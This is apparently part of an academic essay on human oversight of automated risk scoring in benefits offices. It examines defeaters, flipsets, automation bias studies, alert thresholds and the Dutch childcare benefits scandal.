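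The objection is weaker when the evidence is rare. Suppose one claim in 5,000 comes with a hospital letter that explains a long absence. A training set of 10,000 claims would contain about two such letters, too few for a model to learn what they mean, whereas an official understands the letter at once. Evidence that arrives late is a less convincing exception. If an employer's wage report arrives a week after the model scored a claim, the office can usually rescore the claim. Rescoring would not help with a new training programme for jobseekers, because the model has no past cases from which to learn the programme's effect.

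Some evidence is not recorded in any database. A jobseeker may have a verbal job offer, or a specialist may notice during an examination that a claimant cannot do the work listed in her file. A designer could add a field for each such fact, but would have to anticipate it, and someone would still have to collect the information.

Legal limits on data can also justify a separate check. An office may be allowed to ask one claimant for a bank statement when it has a specific doubt, but not to collect everyone's statements for a risk model. This depends on the law, and a rule that keeps health data out of the model may also forbid officials from looking it up.

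A separate check against the register can expose faults in the model. If the register is an input to the model, the model may give it too little weight, or the connection to the register may fail, and the official will see only an ordinary score. A check outside the model would still work and would show how often the model and the register disagree. Using the register in both places would lose this benefit, because the check would no longer be independent.

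But software can run a separate check without showing it to an official. It can compare the flag with the record and hold back any action when they conflict. HMRC's wage check in the Child Benefit pilot was a separate step, which may have made it easy to drop from the rollout. The need for a separate check is therefore a reason to add a second piece of software, while officials' time is better spent on evidence that needs interpretation.

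### What a flipset shows

Sometimes the problem is an input that the model should not have used. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would look for such inputs with flipsets, which are lists of changes to a case that would change a classifier's output. They would check whether changing a protected feature, such as religion, gender or nationality, removes a flag. Spangher and colleagues used flipsets in 2018 to tell people what they could change to get a more favourable decision.

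Consider a simple score that flags any claim with six points or more:

| Feature of the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Declared income differs from the employer's figure | 4 |
| Claimant has a foreign nationality | 2 |
| Claimant moved house in the past year | 1 |

A claimant with all three features has seven points. Software computes her flipsets by changing one feature at a time, then combinations, and keeping the smallest changes that bring the total below six. Changing the nationality leaves five points, which removes the flag. Correcting the income difference also removes it. Changing only the recent move leaves six points, so the flag stays. If the software may change only protected features, it returns nationality alone. With a more complicated model, the software can run altered copies of the claim through the model and check which ones lose the flag.

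The test finds bias mainly in claims near the cut-off. If the claimant had received three more points for missing documents, her nationality would still have added two points, but she would have been over the limit even without them, with eight. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would also report flipsets that combine a protected feature with small changes to other features, which would catch some of these claims. Neither version reliably detects a stand-in for nationality. If the model uses the claimant's birthplace instead, changing her nationality may not change the score.

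The example shows why a flipset of protected features only undercuts the flag, although Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call it a rebutting defeater. Suppose that 4% of claims with five points from other features are irregular, whatever the claimant's nationality. An official who has seen the flag and then learns that the claim has five such points should lower her estimate from 14% to 4%. Someone who had not seen the flag would raise their estimate from the general rate of 2% to 4%, because five points from other features are a mild reason for suspicion.

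Once the official knows the points, she knows the system would have flagged this claim whether or not it was irregular, so the flag's likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.

She should therefore ignore the flag and judge the claim on the remaining evidence, which is a difference between two income figures. The claimant may be the only person who can explain that difference. The office should also remove nationality from the score for everybody.

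### Answers from the affected person

Designers call a system contestable if people can challenge and correct it, both during development and in use. Once the system has flagged someone, letting them contest the flag is also a way to collect defeaters. A bare denial is a weak defeater because honest and dishonest claimants will both deny fraud. To rebut the flag, a claimant has to supply evidence that a dishonest claimant would find hard to produce, such as a payslip or the name of a childcare provider whom an official can call.

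A claimant can supply evidence that a flag is wrong only if she knows what the flag is based on. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest telling applicants which features weighed most heavily, so that they know what kind of evidence to send, but that may not be enough. A claimant told only "travel history" would learn very little. If the office told her "we have a record of your flight to Madrid on 3 May and none of your return", she would know to look for a boarding pass. She also needs to know which rule the office thinks she broke, because the facts on record may be correct and the rule wrong. An office can disclose the records behind one flag without publishing every feature and weight in advance, which would help fraudsters.

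A claimant's answer can prevent harm if it comes before the office acts, but can only help to repair it afterwards. If the invented office suspends payments as soon as the system flags a claim, 980 honest claimants lose money while they look for documents. If it asks them first and keeps paying for another month, it makes at most 160 irregular payments of 500 euros each, or 80,000 euros in total, some of which it may recover. Waiting is harder to justify if a payment is very large or a fraudster could disappear with it.

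An office also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. A rule that presumes flagged claimants are irregular until they show otherwise is initially wrong about 86% of them. It also treats silence as evidence of irregularity. Suppose that 70% of honest claimants and 20% of irregular ones send a satisfactory answer. Of the 422 who do not, 128 are irregular, so silence raises the chance that a claimant is irregular from 14% to 30%. Stopping payments to all silent claimants would still cut off 294 honest people.

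A missing answer is even weaker evidence when people find it hard to reply. If only 30% of honest claimants in some group could send a satisfactory answer, and 20% of irregular claimants in the group did so, a missing answer would raise the chance that a claimant is irregular from 14% to only 16%. The group might include people who cannot read the letter or whose employers give them no payslips. For them, the office should look for the evidence itself before it draws a conclusion.

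A right to reply is also of little use if nobody with authority considers the reply. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to human intervention and to contest a decision, but only for decisions made entirely by automated means. An official's signature may take a case outside the article, even if she did little more than accept the flag. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard without the authority and ability to use information beyond what the system supplied. Claudia Sarra went further in 2020, arguing that contestation requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case. A comment form does not meet that standard unless somebody answers the comments.

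Few claimants can get independent evidence that an output is wrong without help. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. She concluded that their ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. In a separate experiment with online participants, explanations and appeal procedures made decisions seem fairer. That is a reason to offer them, but perceived fairness does not show how many wrong outputs appeals correct.

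Third parties can also see patterns that are hard to see in a single appeal. If an advice centre brings together 40 complaints from seasonal workers, an official may realise that the model has no data on seasonal work, whereas the same complaints could look like unrelated mistakes if handled one by one.

Contestation can fail in the same cases as the other checks. A model may flag a claimant as unusual because she has just moved, a search may find no record of her at the new address, and she may never receive the letter requesting an explanation. The flag, the failed search and the missing reply all result from the same move, so they are not independent grounds for suspicion. When a flag depends on an address, the office should try to reach the claimant another way, such as by telephone or through her employer.

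## Whether operators act on defeaters, and how many to show

An official can receive a good defeater and still follow the system's flag. She may not look at the defeater, may trust the system over it, or may believe it but lack the time or authority to act. Experiments on pilots, medical students and online workers show that people often follow automated advice against the evidence. Few of those experiments tested anything that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would call a defeater, so they are better evidence of how large the problem is than of whether defeaters would reduce it.

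### Weak and strong automation bias

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow a wrong cue against the available evidence, or to do nothing because no cue came. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues called the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment Mosier's group published in 1992, in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so despite contrary readings on the cockpit instruments. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so some pilots would have chosen the wrong engine even without the automated advice.

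A person can show automation bias only if she has access to contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise her role requires could find it in a reasonable time and recognise it as contradictory. An official who follows a flag with no such evidence available is therefore dependent rather than biased, and giving her a defeater makes bias possible. So an office that adds defeaters might measure more automation bias among its staff even though it makes fewer wrong decisions.

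Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. An operator shows weak bias when she follows the system's cue without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and strong bias when she has seen the evidence and follows the cue anyway.

Their example of weak bias is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated system for prescribing drugs. In simple scenarios, incorrect advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

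A 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues is cited as evidence of strong bias. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the system's. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

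The pathologists may have been unsure of themselves and reasonably deferred to a system they thought was better, since Rosbach's group did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the operator feels. That seems right, but it means that a single wrong deference is poor evidence of bias, since anyone who defers to a better judge will sometimes be wrong as a result. Bias should be judged by whether deferring helps over many cases. Here it failed 38 times and succeeded 29 times, a split that chance alone would often produce.

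Their own invented case is more persuasive. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he is not confident. An AI system labels her high-risk. He knows that the system's training data include too few gig workers, which is an undercutting defeater, but he ignores this and follows the system because it has generally served him well.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people follow AI advice against their own judgment. In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), players studied a stranger's earlier choices and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among players who thought the stranger was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled "AI". Advice labeled "expert" had no significant effect. The game is very different from work in a benefits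 office, but many of these players dropped a clear opinion of their own.

### Whether counter-evidence reduces trust

A defeater helps with weak bias. If an official would not have checked the population register herself, the software can check it and show the result beside the flag.

It is less clear that a defeater helps with strong bias, because an operator with strong bias has by definition already seen contrary evidence and not been persuaded by it. Work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues suggests that strong bias will become the main problem once an office has dealt with inattention. When all the relevant data were easy to see, participants' belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would comply with advice that contradicted the data. When the data took effort to find, attention mattered much more. A defeater makes the data easy to see,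 so the officials who still follow a wrong flag are likely to be those who trust the system too much.

Jovchevski and colleagues hope that defeaters will also reduce this trust by making the system's limits more visible. They add that this requires the operator's trust to be sensitive to the limits she perceives, but a strongly biased operator, as they define her, lacks that sensitivity. An older experiment they cite gives another reason for doubt. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err then increased their trust in it. Perhaps people trust a machine more once they understand why it makes mistakes. A warning such as "the model has seen few claims like this one" also explains why the system might err, though only in one case rather than in general.

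This may be one reason to favour rebutting defeaters, as Jovchevski and colleagues do. In their example, a medical system recommends a diagnosis of condition A. An undercutting defeater would give the doctor a reason to doubt the scan or the way the system processed it. A rebutting defeater would be laboratory values from the patient's record that fit condition B better. The doctor then has a rival diagnosis to compare with the system's, and she can explain to a colleague why she chose it.

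The evidence for preferring rebutting defeaters is thin, though. Three quarters of Mosier's pilots shut down the wrong engine even though their instruments showed something close to rebutting evidence. However, nothing pointed out that the readings contradicted the checklist, as a well-designed defeater would. The best experimental support for showing people any kind of defeater comes from a warning about unusual inputs, which is closer to an undercutting defeater. Operators might also trust a rebutting defeater too much because it comes from a second computer. An official who clears every claimant with a register record because of a message on her screen is still deferring to a computer.

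### Reflection machines

The other remedy Jovchevski and colleagues discuss is the reflection machine, a program that questions the operator before she acts on a recommendation. It might ask why the system made this recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible, and what it could have overlooked. Haselager and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 for doctors who use decision-support systems.

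Operators may come to trust the reflection machine as uncritically as they trusted the original system. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because a reflection machine asks questions and does not output facts that could be wrong. But they also say that it may point out inconsistencies in the data or an atypical patient profile. These are factual claims, so a machine that makes them is supplying defeaters in the form of questions, and it can be wrong.

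Without such facts, the machine's questions provide no more evidence about a claim than an "Are you sure?" beside every flag. They also take time on every case, even when nothing is wrong. In the invented benefits office from earlier sections, two minutes of questions for each of the 1,140 flags would add up to 38 hours.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a compulsory dialogue may become a formality. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator wrote, which language models make easier to produce. They also note that the operator and a language model may adapt to each other over months until the questions no longer challenge her. Their paper is a philosophical argument, and they did not test reflection machines or defeaters.

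### The studies behind the 2022 proposal

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp wrote that they were convinced defeaters could help, and that they had cited empirical studies "showing exactly this". They relied on three user experiments, one each on unusual inputs, covariate shift and protected features such as race.

The experiment on unusual inputs supports them best. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so it greatly overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. In the last of four experiments, 800 participants saw two such apartments, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half also saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms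 and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account.

Participants who saw the message moved significantly further from the model's price for both apartments. Among participants who did not see it, those who could see the model's formula corrected the price less than those who could not, but this difference was no longer significant among participants who saw the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with detail, so they failed to notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

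This is evidence that a warning about a particular case can change what people do. But the message named the odd feature, which a typical outlier detector would not do, and anyone who thinks about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms can guess that the model has priced it too high. A message saying only "This claim is unusual" would help an official much less. The researchers also invented both apartments, so they had no sale prices to compare with the estimates and treated movement away from the model's price as an improvement. That is reasonable for these two apartments, because the message never appeared beside a correct output, but it would not be reasonable for a warning that sometimes did. The experiment therefore cannot show what false alarms would do. This matters because participants in the earlier experiments would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately if they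 had followed the model.

Citing a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that lay users without instructions seem to rely on an algorithm more when there is covariate shift than when there is not. This is a good reason to want a warning, but it does not show that people who receive one will heed it.

The study they cite on counterfactuals, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), measured perceived fairness rather than error correction. The researchers trained a model on COMPAS data, with race as an input, and showed 160 online workers its predictions about whether American defendants would reoffend. Each participant saw six cases with one of four styles of explanation and rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it was for the software to make the prediction as it did. One style listed the changes that would have reversed the prediction. In some cases it stated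 that a Black defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white.

Such statements lowered the ratings, but only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third thought it fair or had no firm view. The effect was also statistically fragile. The researchers had expected the counterfactual style to be the best at exposing racial differences in the biased model, but their first analysis found no significant effect (p = 0.66). It became significant (p = 0.03) after they accounted for participants' prior views.

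Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that these counterfactuals can help expose bias to users, which is a fair summary for users who object to the bias. They then infer that the counterfactuals are good candidates for rebutting defeaters, but the study does not support that. Participants could not revise a decision, and a person can consider a prediction unfair and still believe it. The finding about prior views is also a problem for a benefits office, because an official who regards foreign nationality as a sensible ground for suspicion may take "this flag depends on nationality" as a reason to trust the flag.

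Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Vered and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations did not systematically reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it. An office that hopes to use feature attributions as defeaters should therefore test them on its own staff.

### Civil servants and selective adherence

Officials may behave differently from students and online workers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithmic advice despite warning signals from other sources. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants in all three followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert.

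This result suggests that an office should not blame the machine's prestige every time its staff follow a wrong flag. It does not show that civil servants pay attention to defeaters. Someone who ignores warning signs equally, whether the advice comes from a colleague or a computer, would pass this test for automation bias and still suspend an honest claimant's payments.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in the second experiment, for both algorithmic and human advice, but not in the third, which tested civil servants. The third experiment took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger. If so, the effect might return as memories of the scandal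 fade.

Selective adherence could also affect how officials treat defeaters. For example, an official might accept a register record as proof of innocence when the claimant has a Dutch name but suspect a forged registration when the name is foreign. The defeaters would then reduce the total number of wrong decisions but widen the gap between the two groups. To notice this, an office would have to compare how often officials accept the same defeater for different groups, because its overall error rate would not show the gap.

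Experienced staff can sometimes detect errors without any defeater. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

### Reasons, authority and time

In their 2025 paper, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman describe defeaters as a means to operator contestability, which is the operator's ability to challenge an output, rather than the affected person's ability discussed earlier. An operator can contest an output if she has access to the relevant reasons, the authority to act on them, and enough cognitive capacity to do so. Defeaters supply reasons, but the organisation has to give her the authority, and its workload largely determines whether she has enough capacity.

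Sterz and colleagues give a similar but longer list of conditions for effective human oversight. The overseer needs the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and fitting intentions, meaning she must want to reduce the risk. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's list lacks the last condition, which seems worth adding. An official who thinks her job is to catch fraudsters may have the reasons, the authority and the time, and still see no point in looking for evidence that a claimant is honest.

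Caseload targets can make a well-designed defeater useless. Suppose an official has to decide 40 cases in an eight-hour day. An ordinary case takes her 10 minutes, so she has 80 minutes to spare. If 13% of cases come with a defeater, she will see an average of 5.2 a day, and if each takes another 20 minutes to investigate, she needs 104 minutes. She has to ignore some defeaters or miss her target, and her manager will notice only the missed target.

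Requiring people to justify overrides has a similar effect. If an official has to write a page of reasons to reject a flag but can accept one with a click, acting on a defeater may not seem worth the trouble, even if it convinces her. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that such rules make the system's output the default, and people must defend their own judgement against it. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools like COMPAS were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Doctors in the United States who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, may be labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences.

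People in these positions may already understand the system's flaws, so they are not showing automation bias, and more evidence against its outputs would not help them. An office could instead require the same short justification for following a flag despite a defeater as for rejecting the flag. That would remove the advantage of agreeing with the system, but it would also add paperwork for every defeater that is a false alarm.

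It also matters what officials are held accountable for. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance, but not when they were accountable for tracking, one part of the task. By analogy, an office that judges its staff mainly by the number of cases they close holds them accountable for the wrong thing. Judging them by accuracy is harder because the office has to reinvestigate a sample of decisions to learn which were correct.

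A defeater also makes it harder for an official to claim ignorance, even if she had no time or authority to act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated process does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. An office that adds defeaters without reducing caseloads can more easily blame its officials for those decisions.

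### When a defeater is worth showing

Since officials have limited time, somebody has to decide how strong a defeater must be before it appears on the screen. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp set this question aside, though they mention that defeaters take time to consider and that the threshold probably depends on the stakes.

In another invented office, a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. A warning signal fires on 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, giving 350 correct alerts and 950 false alarms. Only 27% of the 1,300 alerts are correct, but the signal is still informative. An output with an alert is more than five times as likely to be wrong as the average output, and an output without one has only a 1.7% chance of being wrong.

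Whether the office should show the alerts depends on what happens next. An alert is worth showing when

q × c × H > t + (1 − q) × w × L

q is the chance that the output is wrong, given the alert, and c is the chance that the alert leads the operator to correct a wrong output that she would otherwise have accepted. H is the harm that a correction avoids. Against this, t is the burden of reviewing the alert, w is the chance that the alert leads her to overturn a correct output, and L is the resulting harm.

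Suppose that H is 1,000 euros, c is 60%, t is 20 euros, w is 10% and L is 500 euros. The two sides are equal when q is about 11%, so an alert with a 27% chance of being correct is well worth showing. If overturning a correct output did 3,000 euros of harm, for example because the office would pay a large false claim, the threshold would rise to 36%, and the office should not show such alerts.

High stakes can therefore raise or lower the threshold. Before a missile launch, the harm of acting on a false alarm is so great that even a weak defeater deserves attention, unless the harm of ignoring a real attack is comparable. c also differs between defeaters, and will often be lower for undercutting ones.

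The result depends heavily on whose harm the office counts. The claimant bears most of H, while the office pays for the review. If the office counted only the 100 euros it spends handling the complaint about a wrongly suspended payment, the threshold would be 64%. The calculation would look rigorous, but officials would see very few defeaters.

The figure of 27% is an average, and the average can hide many alerts that are hardly worth showing. Suppose that the office can make the signal stricter, so that it fires on 50% of the wrong outputs and on 2% of the right ones. With the original costs, the two settings compare as follows:

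| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 440 | 1,300 |
| Alerts that are correct | 250 (57%) | 350 (27%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 150 | 210 |
| Right outputs overturned | 19 | 95 |
| Cost of review | €8,800 | €26,000 |
| Net benefit | €131,700 | €136,500 |

The loose setting adds 860 alerts, of which only 100 (just under 12%) are correct. That rate is barely above the threshold, so nearly tripling the number of alerts increases the net benefit by less than 4%. The calculation also assumes that officials treat each alert with the same care, however many they receive.

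### Alert fatigue

Medicine has the longest experience with computerised warnings, and that experience suggests that people do not consider every warning carefully. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without harm. But someone who dismisses nine alerts out of ten for good reasons may not read the tenth carefully. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones.

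Jovchevski and colleagues expect the same problem with defeaters. If there are too many, operators may ignore them or treat them as formalities. They can also give so much work back to the operator that the system no longer saves her any.

In the invented office, a little fatigue is enough to change which setting is better. If officials review every alert under the strict setting but randomly skip even one in 25 under the loose one, the loose setting becomes the worse choice. They would still make more corrections than under the strict setting, but the extra corrections would not outweigh the additional false alarms and reviews.

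Showing fewer alerts can also lead officials to miss errors, because they may take the absence of an alert as approval. This is the omission error that Mosier's group described. The strict setting gives no alert for 250 of the 500 wrong outputs, compared with 150 under the loose setting. Suppose that officials used to catch a fifth of such errors unaided but stop looking once they have alerts. The office then loses 50 corrections under the strict setting and 30 under the loose one. After accounting for these losses, the loose setting is better again unless officials skip more than about 18% of its alerts. An office therefore needs to observe how its own staff respond to both alerts and their absence before it can choose sensibly between the settings.

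Some design choices reduce the strain without removing any alerts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's formula until the user asks for it, and asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's. In their third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw its formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. The procedure differed from that of their other experiments in several ways, so the comparison with them is not controlled. In a benefits office, officials who had to judge each claim themselves before seeing the system's prediction would also save little time by using it.

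An office could also rank its alerts by expected net benefit and show only as many as its officials have time to investigate. For the official with 40 cases and 80 spare minutes a day, that means four alerts. But a fixed limit works badly on unusual days. If a faulty batch of employer data produced 30 wrong flags in one morning, she would see four of the alerts and would not know about the other 26. The office would therefore need a separate alarm for a sudden rise in the number of alerts.

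## Two benefits scandals as tests of the proposal

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp applied their proposal to one real system, a risk model that the Dutch tax authority used to check applications for childcare benefit. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp list defeaters that might have helped. No official received these defeaters, and some depend on details of the model that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say they could not verify. Official investigations supply some of these details and contradict others.

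Australia's Robodebt scheme tests the proposal differently. It calculated debts with a fixed rule that was unreliable for anyone whose income varied during the year.

### What the Dutch model did

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance. The tax authority works out the final amount later and reclaims any overpayment. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state covers up to 96% of the costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, so poorer families have more to repay if something goes wrong.

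The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits division, Toeslagen, trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance from the family's home to the childcare provider. A scorecard gave points for each indicator, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. Toeslagen also said that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

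An official could check details in the file, telephone the parent, ask for documents by letter or invite her to a counter. The payment might have to wait. The official did not know why the system had selected the case.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a more extreme situation, in which officials learned from the system only whether an application was suspicious and had to decide whether to investigate before they could look at the details. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes no such first stage. It also describes the model as estimating the risk that an application was incorrect. An incorrect application is not necessarily fraudulent, since a parent may have misjudged next year's income. The tax authority called this work supervision. Amnesty International counts it as fraud monitoring, because the authority wrote in its own policy documents that supervision served to detect abuse as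 well as mistakes.

Officials therefore depended on the system less than the 2022 paper suggests, but they still depended on it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that going through a whole file took a long time and that officials tended to view flagged applicants very critically.

### How nationality entered

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the risk score, although the director of Toeslagen said this alone could not produce a high score. The tax authority says it used the indicator from 2013, and the surviving documents show it from March 2016 until October 2018. Developers then removed it because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

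Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mistakenly write that the algorithm misclassified many people with dual nationality, and that "exactly that feature" caused many false positives. The model treated everyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they had, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. A parent with Dutch and Turkish nationality got the same points for this indicator as a parent with only Dutch nationality.

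Dual nationality did matter elsewhere in the tax authority. Toeslagen kept unneeded records of dual nationality, and in January 2020 it still held them for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Staff who investigated organised fraud also requested the nationalities of whole groups of applicants, including second nationalities. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp seem to have conflated these investigations with the risk model. The tax authority had itself caused confusion by telling the regulator in 2017 that it had no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of Toeslagen withdrew that statement in 2019.

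The regulator concluded that both the indicator and the use of nationality in fraud investigations were discriminatory. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the Minister of Finance 2.75 million euros for breaches of data protection law. Amnesty International goes further and calls the model racial profiling because it considers nationality part of ethnicity, but the regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.

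### The proposed defeaters

The defeaters that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest follow their list of error modes, and each depends on some fact about the model or about fraud:

| Proposed defeater | What it depends on | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Most important features, with an uncertainty estimate | Officials lack the model's reasons | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirms it |
| Warning of an unusual application | Some applications differed from the training cases | Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could not verify it |
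| Years of registration and tax payments at the stated address | Fraudsters use fake addresses | True of an earlier fraud with other benefits |
| Notice that fraudsters now choose distant childcare providers | A short distance used to indicate fraud | Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could not verify it |
| Documents from the parent or the childcare provider | The model had not used this information | Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could not find out what the model used |
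| Test of whether changing dual nationality removes the flag | Dual nationality raised the score | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that it did not |

The first is the most promising. Lists of features can be hard to interpret, but a scorecard adds up the points for each indicator, so Toeslagen could have listed the indicators that contributed most without any special explanation method. The score would also have been useful. If officials worked through the 100 highest scores each month, they had 100 cases even when there were few bad applications, and a score well below 0.8 would have been a reason to doubt the flag.

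Toeslagen could have shown officials this information at almost no cost. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that its management purposely gave officials as little information as possible. If so, officials lacked this information because management would not allow them to have it, and a better list of error modes would not have changed that.

The evidence about addresses and taxes comes from the "Bulgarian fraud", in which criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names (rent and healthcare benefits, according to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp). A parent who has paid taxes at the same address for ten years is very unlikely to belong to such a scheme, but she is perhaps no less likely than anyone else to report the wrong number of childcare hours. The model estimated the likelihood that her application contains a mistake. Her record is a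 weak defeater for that claim, though a strong one for the claim that she is an organised fraudster.

Confusing the two claims could also have hurt parents. The director of Toeslagen said the model was meant to find mistakes before payment, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. An official who cleared every long-standing taxpayer would have let some of them build up debts.

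Notices about changing fraud methods would have been hard to attach to the right cases. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest a message that appears when an applicant's Bulgarian nationality weighs heavily in the score, but the model had no indicator for that nationality. Their other example is the distance between home and childcare provider. They think fraudsters probably used to name nearby providers, so once fraudsters switched to distant ones, living near the provider became a sign of honesty. The regulator confirms that distance was an indicator but does not say which distances raised the score. If long distances did, a parent who lived near her provider already had a lower score for that reason, and an official who also treated the short distance as a sign of honesty would have counted the same fact twice.

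They also write that nobody updated the model to reflect the new methods. But the regulator found that Toeslagen retrained it regularly, and obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019. This doesn't show that the model kept up with fraudsters, because retraining helps only if the new examples are labelled correctly. If officials recorded a missing signature as an incorrect application, the model would have learned to find more missing signatures.

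The test for dual nationality would have found nothing, because the model did not use dual nationality. Like the flipsets discussed earlier, a test that changed "not Dutch" to "Dutch" would have worked mainly for foreign parents whose scores were only just high enough for selection. If a foreign parent's score was much higher, the official would have received no information from the test and might have concluded that nationality played no part.

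The regulator proposed combining nationality with the other facts that determine entitlement. Foreign parents are entitled to the benefit if they are EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality, or if they have a valid residence permit. An indicator that included these facts would have predicted entitlement more accurately and made a parent's foreign nationality less likely to count against her. Like the population register in the invented benefits office, this evidence was best used in the model itself.

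### Correct flags and ruinous penalties

All of these defeaters address wrong outputs, but many parents had made a real mistake and were ruined by the penalty. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

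Suppose a family's childcare costs 10,000 euros a year and the state covers 96%. The parents receive 9,600 euros and owe the remaining 400 themselves, but they pay only 300. A proportionate rule might recognise the 9,900 euros of costs they paid. They would be entitled to 9,504 euros and have to return 96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have had to return all 9,600, a hundred times as much.

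A flag on this application would be correct, because the application contains an irregularity. Even if the official could see the whole file, every reason behind the score and ten years of tax payments, the parents would still have failed to pay 100 euros. She might well conclude that they had acted honestly, but honesty was not the condition for keeping the benefit.

The penalties came partly from the law. In a second inquiry that led to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, members of the Dutch lower house investigated why the scandal could happen. The inquiry's chair, Michiel van Nispen (2024), said that the legislature had placed large financial risks on parents who had to estimate their own income, and had included no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules. It had also left the meaning of a key article unclear, which contributed to the all-or-nothing approach.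 A hardship clause lets an official respond to an unjust penalty even when the finding behind it is true, which a defeater cannot do.

The tax authority made matters worse with its own automatic rule. It assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, if an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had either received more than 10,000 euros in a year or had to repay more than 3,000. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. The parents in the example would have exceeded the 3,000-euro limit because of a 100-euro shortfall.

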